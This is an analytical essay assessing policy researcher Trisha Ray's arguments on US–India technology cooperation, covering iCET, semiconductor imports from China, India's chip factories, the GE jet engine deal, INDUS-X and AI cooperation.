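# Trisha Ray on US–India technology cooperation and the iCET initiative

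## Who Trisha Ray is and what iCET was

The US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) was a programme through which the American and Indian governments cooperated in fields such as artificial intelligence, semiconductors, quantum computing, space and advanced telecoms. Officials call technologies "critical and emerging" when they expect them to decide a country's security and economic strength. President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced iCET in May 2022, their national security advisers launched it in January 2023, and it ran under that name until early 2025. Trisha Ray, a technology policy researcher who has worked in New Delhi and Washington, wrote about the partnership while it was taking shape. She favours closer cooperation, largely because of China. She was optimistic about iCET but also saw friction over trade, competition rules and visas.

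### Ray's career and writings

Ray studied journalism in Delhi and earned a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University. At the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, she worked on AI governance, data protection, cybersecurity and semiconductors and chaired its technology conference, CyFy, according to the Atlantic Council's *Trisha Ray*, her staff biography. In 2023 she was deputy director of ORF's Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. By November of that year she had moved to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, where she became associate director and resident fellow at the GeoTech Center. She still held that post in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Trisha Ray*, her speaker page at another Washington think tank. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Trisha Ray* lists her current focus as "sovereign AI", meaning countries'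 attempts to run AI on their own terms, and scaling AI safely across jurisdictions. Her paper on India's data protection law appears in a conference volume edited by Joshi and Sundar (2026).

Her views on US–India technology appear in a handful of short texts, not all of which she wrote alone. She and four others wrote the June 2022 ORF report *India-U.S. Relations* (Carmack, Mathur and colleagues, 2022), which covers defence, counterterrorism and trade as well as cybersecurity and AI, and its recommendations are the group's rather than hers alone.

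Rajagopalan and Ray's *US-India Technology Sharing* (2023) came next, as an essay for a series that the Hoover Institution at Stanford ran with ORF. Rajeswari Rajagopalan, the first author, was then director of the ORF centre where Ray was deputy. The two set out to describe the technological challenge from China and the room for a joint response. They describe most American and Indian efforts as unilateral and, oddly, never mention iCET, although they cite a newspaper article of 11 March 2023 and so were still working on the essay well after the January launch. The essay is good evidence of why Ray wanted cooperation, but it doesn't show what she thought of iCET.

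In November 2023, Ray and Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, were guests on the Brookings podcast *India's technology competition with China*. The host, Tanvi Madan, asked mainly about India's rivalry with China, so Ray discussed the United States only in passing.

Her fullest account of iCET is a chapter in *Aligned but Autonomous*, a volume on US–India relations under Modi that the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) published in April 2024. It runs to six pages plus endnotes. In October ORF republished the chapter as a brief, *India-U.S. Technology Ties* (2024), and noted that the first version had appeared in the book, so the two count as one argument. The brief keeps the opening paragraph almost word for word, but changes the claim that India "is a sea of contradictions" to say that it "can appear to be" one. It also repeats the chapter's figures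 on chip imports from China. Ray also wrote for the magazine The Diplomat in September 2024.

The abstract, which the blog post *India-U.S. Technology Ties* (2024) quotes, has a more doubtful tone. In April Ray had ended by predicting that momentum would keep building as both countries went into elections. The October abstract instead raises the question of whether the two sides can overcome their friction over immigration and the conduct of US technology giants, "especially as the US undergoes a change in leadership".

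### A framework without treaty force

iCET began as one bullet point in the White House's *Readout of President Biden's Meeting with Prime Minister Modi of India* (2022). The two men met in Tokyo on 24 May 2022, the day of a summit of the Quad. The Quad is the grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States; the four countries revived it in 2017, and since 2021 it has had its own working group on critical and emerging technologies. The Indian Prime Minister's Office gave slightly more detail on iCET, which was to link government, universities and industry in AI, quantum computing, 5G and 6G, biotechnology, space and semiconductors.

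Both governments wrote of a "launch" that day, but iCET's launch is usually dated to its first formal meeting, held eight months later in Washington on 31 January 2023. Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, the national security advisers to Biden and Modi, led the meeting. The day before, they had met with the US commerce secretary and more than 40 chief executives, university presidents and other guests.

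Even people close to the subject had trouble defining iCET. Chaudhuri (2023), in *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?*, found only four substantive official references to it in public. Rudra Chaudhuri was then director of Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, and journalists kept asking him what "the deal" was. He told them there wasn't one. iCET was "more of a charter", a framework for eight to ten streams of work, and within each stream officials, companies or universities would have to strike their own deals. He contrasted it with the 2008 US–India nuclear deal, a single agreement that took enormous effort to negotiate, and with the 2012 Defense Technology and Trade Initiative, which dealt only with defence.

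iCET was not legally binding. Its public record consists of readouts, press releases and fact sheets full of words like "welcoming", "noting" and "promoting". Neither legislature had anything to ratify, and iCET could not change either country's law. For example, in the launch fact sheet, the White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023), the administration undertook to work with Congress to lower barriers to exports of high-performance computers and their source code to India. Almost seventeen months later, the administration was still working with Congress to lower them, according to the White House's *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024).

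Such barriers are export controls, rules that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They matter most for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. According to Carnegie India (2024), 25 percent of US exports to India needed a licence in 1999, compared with 0.1 percent in 2008.

### The six pillars

Ray sorts iCET's work into six pillars, which follow the headings of the 2023 fact sheet. The right-hand column gives one concrete item for each pillar, from that fact sheet or the one the two governments issued after their second meeting in June 2024.

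| Pillar | What Ray puts under it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation ecosystems | Research partnerships and standards in AI, quantum technologies and high-performance computing | A joint quantum coordination mechanism for industry, universities and government (White House, 2023) |
| Defence innovation and technology | Co-production, and research on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | A quick US review of General Electric's application to produce jet engines jointly for Indian-built aircraft (White House, 2023) |
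| Semiconductor supply chains | Joint ventures for chip factories in India, workforce development, a long-term assessment | A "readiness assessment" by the two countries' chip industry associations, finished by June 2024 (White House, 2024) |
| Space | Commercial collaboration, training, ties between NASA and its Indian counterpart, ISRO | Advanced training for an Indian astronaut at NASA's Johnson Space Center (White House, 2023) |
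| STEM talent (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) | University partnership and research collaboration | A task force of American universities and Indian institutions, to recommend research partnerships (White House, 2023) |
| Next-generation telecoms | 5G, 6G and Open RAN | A $5 million US grant to the firms Qualcomm and Mavenir to test Open RAN in India with the operator Bharti Airtel (White House, 2024) |

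Open RAN is a way to build mobile networks with parts from different suppliers, so that an operator doesn't depend on a single one.

Most of this is modest, consisting of task forces, studies and small grants. Even on the jet engines, the United States committed only to reviewing an application quickly. The largest sum in the 2024 fact sheet is a little over $90 million, from both governments over five years, for a joint research institute. Ray's six pillars describe iCET as it stood at the launch, and by 2024 the agenda had shifted. Biotechnology had its own heading, as did clean energy and critical minerals, while STEM talent no longer had one.

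Her evidence of early results also needs care because her examples are announcements. She writes that within a year the two sides had announced partnerships ranging from joint chip research to a "Quantum Entanglement Exchange Programme". Her source for the chip research is a Purdue University press release about its own agreement with India.

### Why the national security advisers mattered to her

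Ray thinks it significant that Sullivan and Doval ran the process themselves, because this indicates "the level of leadership buy-in". She doesn't explain how that would help, but the guest list for the first meeting suggests a reason. The American side included the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation and senior officials from the State, Commerce and Defense departments. India sent, among others, the heads of its space agency and defence research organisation and its top telecoms official. Work on a jet engine or a supercomputer may need the consent of several of these bodies, and no single ministry has authority over the rest, but a national security adviser at least speaks for the leader. EastMojo's *Biden to meet PM Modi in Japan* (2023) reports Biden's press secretary as saying that the president and Modi had directed their advisers to take on the work.

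Chaudhuri made a similar point about the "convening ability" of the two national security councils, but added a caution that Ray leaves out. The councils did not own iCET. Ministries would still have to loosen their rules, and companies and universities would have to do most of the work.

On the Brookings podcast, Ray said that leadership on both sides was driving the momentum. She had "not seen things move this fast in bureaucracy before", especially on semiconductors. This was an impression, but she had watched the field from Delhi for years. However, the two governments had planned the second iCET meeting for New Delhi in 2023, and Sullivan and Doval didn't hold it until 17 June 2024. Their deputies held a review meeting in December 2023.

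Leadership from the top also has a weakness, because leaders leave office. In her ORF chapter, Ray instead relied on the "range and depth of institutional relationships" between the two countries to carry the partnership through the elections. The two claims are hard to reconcile. If institutions sustain the cooperation, it matters less who chairs the meetings, but if the bureaucracy moves because leaders push it, a new president can let it stall. The October abstract raises this problem when it asks about a change in leadership. The cooperation continued after Biden's presidency under a new name. According to Carnegie India's *India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group*, the two sides announced a follow-on initiative, TRUST, during Modi's visit to the United States in February 2025.

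### A "culmination", and of what

Ray's largest claim about iCET is that it was "the culmination of a decade-long effort" to make India an emerging technology power as well as a recipient of others' technology. She traces the foundations back further than a decade.

In the late 1990s, companies feared that software that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, and Indian IT firms such as TCS and Wipro won a good deal of the repair work. In Ray's account, this work led to larger projects and clients. Infosys, another Indian firm, listed on the Nasdaq in 1999, and Wipro listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2000. That same year, as relations improved after the Cold War, the Indian and US governments set up the India–US Science and Technology Forum, which they both fund. It supports fellowships, training and joint research centres in fields including health, clean energy and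 biotechnology.

Indian nationals received more H-1B and L-1 visas than any other nationality in fiscal year 2014. The United States issued them 101,800 H-1B visas, which are for workers in specialised jobs. They also made up 29.6 percent of recipients of L-1 visas, which allow companies to transfer staff to their American offices.

Ray could also have listed the High Technology Cooperation Group of 2002, which somewhat eased exports of dual-use goods to India, and a 2009 joint fund with up to $3 million a year to bring shared inventions to market (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). In March 2021 the US and India added an initiative for joint research on AI.

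All this shows long and close contact, but it is weaker evidence of an effort to raise India's standing. Much of it involved India supplying skilled labour to American companies, an older relationship that Ray thinks the country has been growing out of. Her history also leaves out the bad years. Madan recalled on the podcast that, after some early American help with India's space and nuclear programmes, export controls and Indian resentment of them made technology a source of friction for a long time.

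Other sources support the claim better. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that India now has a range of strengths in space, defence, manufacturing, parts of AI and low-cost biotechnology that it did not have two decades earlier, and that these give the partnership a new basis. Some of the push also came from Washington. Carmack and colleagues point out that in October 2020 a US national commission on AI proposed a "US-India Strategic Tech Alliance" for research, innovation, talent, defence and security, and iCET later took up much of this. By the account Ray gave Madan, the ambition is closer to seventy-five years old than to ten, because it dates from independence, when Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, wanted India to import the knowledge along with the technology.

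"Culmination" still seems the wrong word. A few pages later in the same chapter, Ray describes India's closeness with the United States as being in "relative adolescence", and on the podcast she conceded that it might be in its infancy. The January 2023 fact sheet fits that description better, since nearly every item in it is something to start. It also shows India in both roles Ray describes, as a partner in joint research on quantum technology and AI, and as a country that hopes to receive American jet engine technology and sends its astronaut to NASA for training.

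## Why Ray thinks the two countries should cooperate: China and semiconductors

Ray's case for cooperation starts with China. She argues, most clearly in her ORF chapter, that India and the United States both depend on Chinese technology and that Beijing has used such dependence to put pressure on other countries. Both governments have responded, but mostly alone. The Hoover essay, which she wrote with Rajagopalan, argues that they would get further by working together.

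### Dependence and leverage

Nearly all of Ray's evidence of dependence on China concerns India. Chinese investment abroad peaked in 2016, and some of it went to Indian start-ups. Alibaba, Tencent and Didi Chuxing backed companies such as the payments platform Paytm, the ride-hailing app Ola and the online retailer Flipkart. By her figures, India also bought most of its semiconductors from China.

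She writes much less about the United States. In an endnote to her Observer Research Foundation chapter, she notes that Americans and Chinese do more joint research and investment with each other than Indians do with China. In Rajagopalan and Ray's account, the American problem is different because decades of trade and investment carried advanced technology to China and helped make it a rival. So India worries mainly about what it buys from China, and the United States about what it has sold there. These concerns can lead to quite different policies, since India needs new suppliers while Washington wants to keep China from getting certain chips and machines.

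Ray's example of leverage is from 2010. After Japan detained a Chinese trawler in disputed waters, China reportedly threatened to stop selling it rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and electronics. Japan was then the largest buyer, and between 2000 and 2010 it got 78.3 percent of its rare earths from China. It has since cut that share to below 50 percent, so a country can reduce this kind of dependence, but slowly. One old example, which Ray hedges with "reportedly", offers little support for her claim that Beijing has done this "time and time again".

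The Hoover essay describes other kinds of exposure to China. State support let Huawei sell 5G equipment cheaply, which made its customers' networks vulnerable. TikTok sends user data to China and gives Chinese authorities some control over what users see. During the border fighting of 2020–21, Chinese hacking groups attacked India's transport sector and Maharashtra's electricity grid. The essay also cites a 168 percent rise in cyberattacks across the region between 2020 and 2021, but its endnote shows that the figure comes from a security company and compares only May 2021 with May 2020.

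### What each country did, and what they might do together

India restricted Chinese investment, apps and telecoms vendors within about a year. In April 2020 the commerce ministry required government approval for investments from any country that "shares a land border" with India, which in practice meant China. In June, two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops in the Galwan valley, the government banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok. It accused the apps of sending users' data abroad without authorisation but published no evidence, as Kotasthane complained on the Brookings podcast. The government also left Chinese vendors out of its 5G trials and, in 2021, didn't invite them to the briefing on its new "trusted vendor" rules.

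Ray disagrees with the common view that all this was a reaction to Galwan, and the timing supports her, since the investment rule came before the clash. She also recalled that during an earlier border crisis, at Doklam in 2017, the defence ministry told soldiers to delete a number of Chinese apps. She is less consistent about Huawei. The Hoover essay says that India banned it from 5G, and on the podcast Ray also spoke of a ban, but Kotasthane pointed out that India never formally banned Huawei or ZTE. She is more careful in her chapter, which calls the measures "somewhat circuitous".

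The United States subsidised its own chip industry through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Rajagopalan and Ray also consider these measures unilateral. They note one early exception, in which the United States and India jointly warned others about Huawei, but give no detail.

They propose cooperation in three areas:

- **Apps.** The United States could join India in banning Chinese apps.
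- **Supply chains.** It could bring India into "friendshoring", which means moving supply chains to countries regarded as political partners. India would design and make things that it now buys from China, and the United States would have to provide the technology.
- **Cyberattacks.** The two could share intelligence, investigate attacks together and agree on which attacks deserve retaliation, and by whom. Retaliation could be as mild as publishing the details of a Chinese operation.

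The essay simply asserts that joint action works better, and I think this is much truer of some proposals than of others.

A ban on TikTok protects Indian users regardless of what the United States does, but India can't stop buying Chinese components until someone else sells them or helps India make them.

The United States eventually acted on TikTok, but not in the way the essay proposed. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Donald Trump repeatedly put off enforcing it. In January 2026, ByteDance handed the business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20 percent. Washington had come to share India's view of the risk, but it changed the app's ownership instead of removing the app as India had, and neither country needed the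 other's help.

### How many of India's chips come from China?

Ray writes that India imported $5.38 billion worth of semiconductors in 2021, of which $4.25 billion, or 79 percent, came from China. She says that India depends on China particularly for digital integrated circuits and memory, the chips that process and store data, but her figures don't measure that dependence.

Her endnote cites a page from the trade database OEC on "semiconductor devices", which is customs category 8541. TrendEconomy's *Annual International Trade Statistics by Country (HS)* (2024) shows that this category includes diodes, transistors, LEDs and solar cells, including whole solar panels. Integrated circuits have their own category, 8542. In 2023, transistors, diodes and similar small parts made up only about a fifth of India's imports under 8541.

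Solar equipment probably made up most of the rest in 2021. India imported $3.52 billion worth of solar cells and modules that year, about 90 percent of it from China, according to the trade magazine Construction World. If the two sources count in the same way, solar accounts for roughly $3.2 billion of Ray's $4.25 billion.

The growth rates have the same problem. Ray reports that imports from China grew 160 percent in a year and 53 percent over three years. Those rates imply imports of about $2.8 billion in 2018 and $1.6 billion in 2020, which means much of the one-year increase was a recovery from a bad year. Solar imports rose 641 percent in 2021 as developers restarted projects that the pandemic had delayed. By Construction World's numbers, Chinese solar sales to India grew by about $2.8 billion, more than the $2.6 billion increase in Ray's figure. Her one-year rate is still close to the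 rate for actual chips, since The Hindu reported that India's imports of integrated circuits from China rose 147 percent that year.

| Category and year | India's imports | From China | Chinese share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semiconductor devices, 2021 | $5.38 billion | $4.25 billion | 79% | Ray's chapter |
| Semiconductor devices, 2022 | $4.55 billion | $3.1 billion | 68% | OEC |
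| Semiconductor devices, 2023 | $6.75 billion | $3.85 billion | 57% | TrendEconomy |
| Integrated circuits, 2023 | $18.6 billion | $9.66 billion | 52% | OEC |

The databases don't agree exactly (TrendEconomy has $5.95 billion for 2022), so the fall in the Chinese share of semiconductor devices is approximate. The last row matters most for Ray's argument. China supplied about half of India's integrated circuits in 2023, while Taiwan supplied 19 percent and South Korea 14 percent. Ray therefore overstated China's share but greatly understated the money involved. Chinese sales of integrated circuits to India nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023, well after India introduced its restrictions.

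These numbers may even be a little low, because some Chinese goods reach India through other places. *China's export to India via other countries* (2022), from the Indian government's trade statistics office (DGCI&S), found that about 10 percent of Chinese-origin imports came through Hong Kong during most of the 2021–22 financial year.

India's combined imports in the two customs categories rose from $21.6 billion in 2021–22 to $30.3 billion in 2024–25, according to *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a roadmap from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Imports still meet 90 to 95 percent of Indian demand. Ray's conclusion that India depends heavily on foreign chips, and on China most of all, still holds after the correction.

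### Subsidies and factories

On the podcast, Ray called semiconductors a "sunrise sector" for the US–India partnership and attributed this to a "confluence of incentives". American companies were under pressure from their government and shareholders to examine their supply chains and find a base besides China. The CHIPS Act offered them money. India's central government had its own subsidies, and its states added cheap land, water and electricity.

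Ray doesn't explain how the CHIPS Act helps India. The act pays companies to build in the United States, so in that respect India is a competitor. But the act also limits how far those companies may expand chip production in China, which presumably helps India by giving them a reason to look elsewhere in Asia.

India had tried to build a chip industry before, as Ray described in a June 2023 history of its chip policy for ORF, adapted from a paper she had co-written. The government set up a state company, Semiconductor Complex Ltd., in 1984 with licensed foreign technology, and by the end of the decade India was only about two years behind the leading manufacturers. A fire badly damaged the company's plant in 1989. Cheap imports followed the economic reforms of 1991, and promised subsidies, especially for electricity, didn't arrive.

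A 2007 policy set a target of three fabs, factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Intel and a consortium using AMD's technology showed interest, but the policy came late and required a high minimum investment, and neither project went ahead. Two more consortia got letters of intent in 2013–14. One withdrew in 2016 over the cost, and the government cancelled the other's permit in 2019 after years of late paperwork.

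Ray concludes that chip companies work to faster timetables than governments do. Each delay in subsidies, land or permits makes an established hub look like the safer choice. A good strategy also needs quick approvals and reliable power and water.

The latest attempt has already gone further than those. India has approved 12 projects worth about Rs 1.64 trillion (roughly $17 billion): one silicon fab, two compound semiconductor fabs and nine packaging plants, according to IANS's *India approves 12 chip manufacturing projects* (2026). Five were in commercial production by 17 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026).

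Modi opened the first two plants in February and March. The third, CG Semi's $870 million plant at Sanand in Gujarat, can initially package 200 million chips a year, according to Stan (2026), in *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*. It went from groundbreaking to production in 27 months, which the technology minister credited partly to the state government's cooperation, according to IANS (2026), in *5 semiconductor plants likely to be operational in India by 2026 end*. Ray had asked for that kind of speed. *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the newest two plants, CDIL's in Mohali and Suchi Semicon's, also assemble and test chips.

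Packaging is the last stage of production, when a company encloses and tests chips that a fab has made. Packaging is useful, but India still has to import the silicon. Work on the one silicon fab, which Tata Electronics is building at Dholera in Gujarat, has gone more slowly. Tata had planned to start commercial production by the end of 2026, but the minister now expects it to start in mid-2028, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *印度本土芯片梦受挫* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

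Hsiao (2026) reported in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* that the fab will also begin with 90-nanometre technology, which is decades old, rather than the newer 28-nanometre process that Tata had advertised. Tata replied that it had always meant to start with older processes, although its parent company's annual report had named 28 nanometres as the starting point. In September 2026 Tata announced partnerships to speed up the work, according to Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026).

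*Sustaining Momentum in U.S.-India Technology Ties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts fabs that have moved from approval to construction among the "measurable outcomes" of iCET, the Quad and related channels. The list of partners in *India's chip push* (Firoz, 2026) suggests a smaller American role. Micron, an American memory company, got approval in June 2023 for a large packaging plant at Sanand. But Tata is working with Powerchip of Taiwan at Dholera, CG Power with Renesas of Japan, and HCL with Foxconn, also of Taiwan.

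India has also put up a great deal of the money. Its 2021 programme had a budget of Rs 760 billion, and in July 2026 the government approved another Rs 1.275 trillion, according to IANS's *India approves 12 chip projects* (2026). Ray's "confluence" is best supported as a description of Indian subsidies coinciding with a worldwide search for alternatives to China, and there is weaker evidence that American policy was decisive.

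### The disagreement with Kotasthane

Ray and Kotasthane agreed on the podcast that India had stopped treating Chinese technology as a purely economic matter, but they disagreed about how far to take this. Kotasthane wants a narrow definition of what is critical. He would keep Chinese firms out of telecom networks, but he doesn't think all chips are strategic. He argued that it would be very hard for China to hide a back door in chips bound for India without someone noticing. China built up its own industry by working with American companies, and India could do the same with Chinese ones. The government had already relaxed its investment rule for some of Apple's Chinese suppliers, because Apple could hardly make phones in India without them.

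Ray answered that Beijing "has proven capable of weaponizing all sorts of flows", so any connection can become a vulnerability. She said India should ask what it could do in each area if China cut off cooperation. When Madan invited her to argue the point further, she said, "I do disagree, but I'd rather not end on a combative note", and turned to what India should do at home.

It's a pity they left it there, because they were partly talking about different dangers. Kotasthane's point about back doors addresses spying, but Ray was worried about supply, and a component with no back door can still stop a factory if it doesn't arrive. Elsewhere in the conversation, Kotasthane does address supply, saying that India and its partners should together be present along the whole supply chain and that no adversary should dominate any one segment. Ray's question about a cut-off leads to much the same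 test, and she even conceded that "not everything needs to be strategic". They still differ mostly on the burden of proof. Kotasthane would allow a Chinese link unless there is a specific reason not to, and Ray would want to see the fallback first.

Events in 2025 gave both Ray and Kotasthane some support. In April, during a tariff fight with Washington, China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rule covered buyers everywhere, and Indian carmakers soon warned of shortages. This was the kind of danger that concerned Ray, a supplier restricting exports rather than spying through its products, and a much better example than the one from 2010. But India kept its ties with China. Modi went there that August for the first time in seven years, and direct flights resumed in October. India was still trying to do business with a supplier it didn't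 trust, which is closer to what Kotasthane had recommended.

The magnet shortage also supports a warning Ray gave on the podcast. Madan had asked whether India wants the United States to win its technology competition with China. Kotasthane said yes. Ray agreed that the United States was the preferable partner but quoted a Korean saying: "in a fight between whales, the shrimp's back is broken". She said Indian policymakers fear that an escalation could hurt India too. This complicates her case for cooperation, because the rivalry that sends chip companies to India can also interrupt the supplies that Indian factories need.

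### What the Quad is for

The Quad's technology working group covers design principles, standards, supply chains, a wider choice of telecom vendors and the monitoring of new technologies. Ray called the Quad's results "fairly impressive" and half-jokingly thanked Xi Jinping for them, since Chinese aggression had done much to bring the four countries together.

She sees three uses for the Quad from India's side. It can be a starting point for working with the rest of the region, especially the Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN. It lets India discuss its views on technical standards with friendly governments first, so that the four can take a more united position in international bodies. It also helps India promote its own ideas abroad, such as digital public infrastructure, the open identity and payment systems it has built at home.

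None of these would do much to reduce what India buys from China. They are mainly about influence, and they fit Ray's view of India as a technology power in its own right better than they fit her argument about dependence. She also mentioned that the common front failed when India proposed its own 5G standard, 5Gi, which ran "completely contrary" to what the Quad's 5G group had been discussing. The four countries settled the matter quickly, but Ray took it as a sign that India "can sometimes go its own way".

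## Defence technology and AI, from iCET to TRUST

iCET's nearest predecessor was a military programme. In 2012 the two governments set up the Defense Technology and Trade Initiative (DTTI) to develop and produce defence equipment together, so that India would do more than buy it. In her Observer Research Foundation chapter, Ray concedes that DTTI had a "lacklustre track record". She still calls it "an extraordinary leap forward", because officials made a concerted effort to clear bureaucratic hurdles. In her view it took off only from 2018, partly because the United States gave India STA-1 that year, a trade status that spares many controlled exports an individual licence. Only treaty allies had held it before.

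In a 2022 report, Carmack, Ray and their colleagues describe several small "pathfinder" projects under DTTI, none of which reached production. The first Trump administration cut the working groups from eight to five, and in 2019 the two sides chose drones, light small arms and aircraft support systems as candidates for joint work. In 2021 they agreed to spend $11 million each on a prototype drone that an aircraft could launch in flight. Carmack and colleagues urged both governments to give the initiative "a win", which suggests they thought it was struggling.

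The wider defence relationship did speed up. Between 2016 and 2020 the two countries signed agreements on logistics, encrypted communications and geospatial intelligence, and another that lets Washington share classified data with Indian defence firms. Ray's date fits these agreements better than it fits DTTI.

iCET put defence alongside civilian technology, and its planners came to defence rather late. At a large planning meeting in December 2022, the talk was mostly of chips, AI and quantum computing, according to Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024), in *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, an assessment for Carnegie India. By the launch a month later, defence was at the heart of the agenda.

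### How INDUS-X works

The India–US Defense Acceleration Ecosystem (INDUS-X) links defence start-ups, investors and researchers in the two countries. Officials and outside experts began planning it in Delhi in April 2023 and had it ready in time for Modi's state visit to Washington that June.

The agencies that run it are the US Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office in California that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and India's Innovation for Defence Excellence (iDEX), which supports start-ups for the defence ministry. Together they set "joint challenges", competitions in which companies propose solutions to a military problem such as undersea communication or surveillance from space. The programme also includes summits, exhibitions, university workshops and a scheme to give each country's firms access to the other's test sites.

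DTTI depended on the two governments to choose projects and push them through. INDUS-X leaves most of that to companies, and the governments mainly help them meet. A Silicon Valley investor told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that INDUS-X had given both sides "discoverability", and American participants repeatedly said they hadn't known India had serious private space companies.

Start-ups that win a challenge still need investment and orders to survive for long. By October 2024 the two governments had discussed a joint investment fund for more than a year without creating one, and Carnegie India's researchers were still asking for clarity about whether either military would buy what the challenges produced. Ray doesn't mention INDUS-X in her chapter, although it had been running for ten months when the chapter came out.

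### The jet engine

India's plan to make the GE F414 engine domestically is a better test of iCET than any start-up programme, because jet engines are among the technologies the United States has guarded most closely. The F414 would power the Mk2, a planned version of India's Tejas light fighter. GE Aerospace would teach Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL), the state-owned aircraft maker, to produce the engine.

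The American government moved quickly. GE and HAL signed a memorandum of understanding on 22 June 2023, the State Department notified Congress on 28 July, and by the end of August the thirty days for objections had passed without any. GE would reportedly transfer 80 percent of the technology, compared with 58 percent under terms that the two governments had discussed a decade earlier, and the transfer would include eleven areas that had been off limits. (Chaudhuri and Bhandari attach these figures to an order for 99 F404 engines. They seem to have run two engines together, since the F404 is the older model that HAL buys from GE for the current Tejas.)

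That left GE and HAL to agree on a contract, which they were still negotiating in October 2024. Insiders complained about delays, but Chaudhuri and Bhandari saw no sign that the deal was off track, and assumed that HAL's long relationship with Russian firms was one of the subjects under discussion. No report turned up from the following two years that the companies had either signed a production contract or given up.

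GE's record with the F404 in the meantime is not encouraging. HAL received its seventh engine for the Tejas Mk1A in July 2026 after a delay of several months, while completed airframes waited for engines, according to IANS's *HAL receives another GE engine to accelerate Tejas Mk-1A fighter production* (2026). GE had promised 24 to 26 engines a year from 2026. Rana (2026) reported in *GE ships three more F404 engines to HAL* that the total had reached ten by early September, when the aircraft was more than two years behind schedule and HAL had not yet delivered the first one. Four more engines had arrived by October, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran.

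Late deliveries of one GE engine give India a reason to want production at home and to look for other partners, though they don't prove that GE will be slow to share another. In August 2026 HAL agreed with Safran of France to design a new military helicopter engine through their joint venture, according to *HAL and Safran agree to co-develop Aravalli engine for helicopters* (Singsit, 2026). That is more ambitious than the F414 plan, under which HAL would learn to make an engine that GE has already designed.

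It is also unclear how much credit iCET deserves, because the jet engine plan is older than iCET. Chaudhuri and Bhandari leave open whether the plan was an iCET success or an old agreement that officials "repackaged". But they think White House pressure got it through the American bureaucracy, an effort that one negotiator told them "broke a lot of eggs".

A simpler deal did close on 15 October 2024, when India signed for 31 American MQ-9B drones that the two countries had been discussing since at least 2016. Pricing, technology transfer and an alleged Indian plot to kill someone on American soil had all delayed it. The deal was mainly a sale, and sales have always been the easier part of the relationship. An analyst quoted in Lokmat Times makes the same point, and expects joint development to do best in newer fields such as underwater drones and defences against drones, where India has a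 need and the United States has the technology.

### What iCET did for AI

Biden and Modi added detail to iCET's plans for AI research and standards in their joint statement of June 2023. They announced a $2 million grant programme for joint work on AI and quantum technologies, encouraged companies and governments to build supercomputing facilities in India, and promised to work together on trustworthy AI, including generative AI. The United States also said it would try to help India's main supercomputing centre, C-DAC, join an American-led institute for advanced computing.

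Sixteen months later, Chaudhuri and Bhandari had "not seen much happen" on AI apart from "Track 1.5" meetings, which bring officials together with industry and outside experts. They had helped to run one in December 2023, so they had no obvious reason to play down the results. At that meeting, American officials explained Biden's new executive order on AI, and the Indian participants explained how they were thinking about computing capacity. An AI computing cluster was on its way to India, but Chaudhuri and Bhandari saw no sign of the promised help for C-DAC, and they don't say what became of the grants.

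At iCET's midterm review that same December, officials again stressed how much AI mattered to the partnership, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But "trustworthy AI" has no company seeking a contract, as a semiconductor plant or a drone sale does. The one large thing India did want from Washington was computing power, but in January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration put India in the second tier of its new worldwide limits on AI chip exports. Chaudhuri (2025), in *What is the India–United States TRUST Initiative?*, compares this to promising India business class and then seating it at the back of coach.

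### Military AI

Ray writes almost nothing about military AI in her texts on iCET. In the Hoover essay, Rajagopalan and Ray mention only that armed forces need advanced chips. The ORF chapter lists AI under research and surveillance under defence, without connecting the two.

The 2022 report with Carmack and others recommends that the two countries agree on common principles for defence uses of AI and begin with explainable AI, methods that help users understand why a model produced a given output. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, already had a project on this. India had set up a Defence AI Council to guide its armed forces, but explainability wasn't a declared part of its agenda. According to the report, cooperation on military AI had been slow, probably because Washington was wary of India's ties with Russia, but there were signs that this wariness was easing. The report's sections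 are unsigned, so there is no way to tell whether the recommendation was Ray's.

Explainability is a sensible place to start, because two militaries can compare methods for checking a model without showing each other their weapons. But the first concrete step under iCET came from companies. By June 2023 the US Space Force had signed a research agreement with two Indian start-ups, 114 AI and 3rdiTech, which were to develop AI and semiconductor components with the American drone maker General Atomics. Three years later, people in the field were still mostly making proposals. In May 2026, according to IANS's *US-India push AI defence cooperation*, speakers called for shared data, joint training and work on control of the electromagnetic spectrum, and expected much of the joint development to come over the next decade.

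### Ray's optimism and Carnegie India's audit

The Observer Research Foundation republished Ray's chapter on 11 October 2024, and Chaudhuri and Bhandari's assessment appeared twelve days later. Ray wrote that people on both sides were "bullish" and that iCET and similar initiatives would "only see the two grow closer in the coming decade". Chaudhuri and Bhandari conclude that iCET is delivering.

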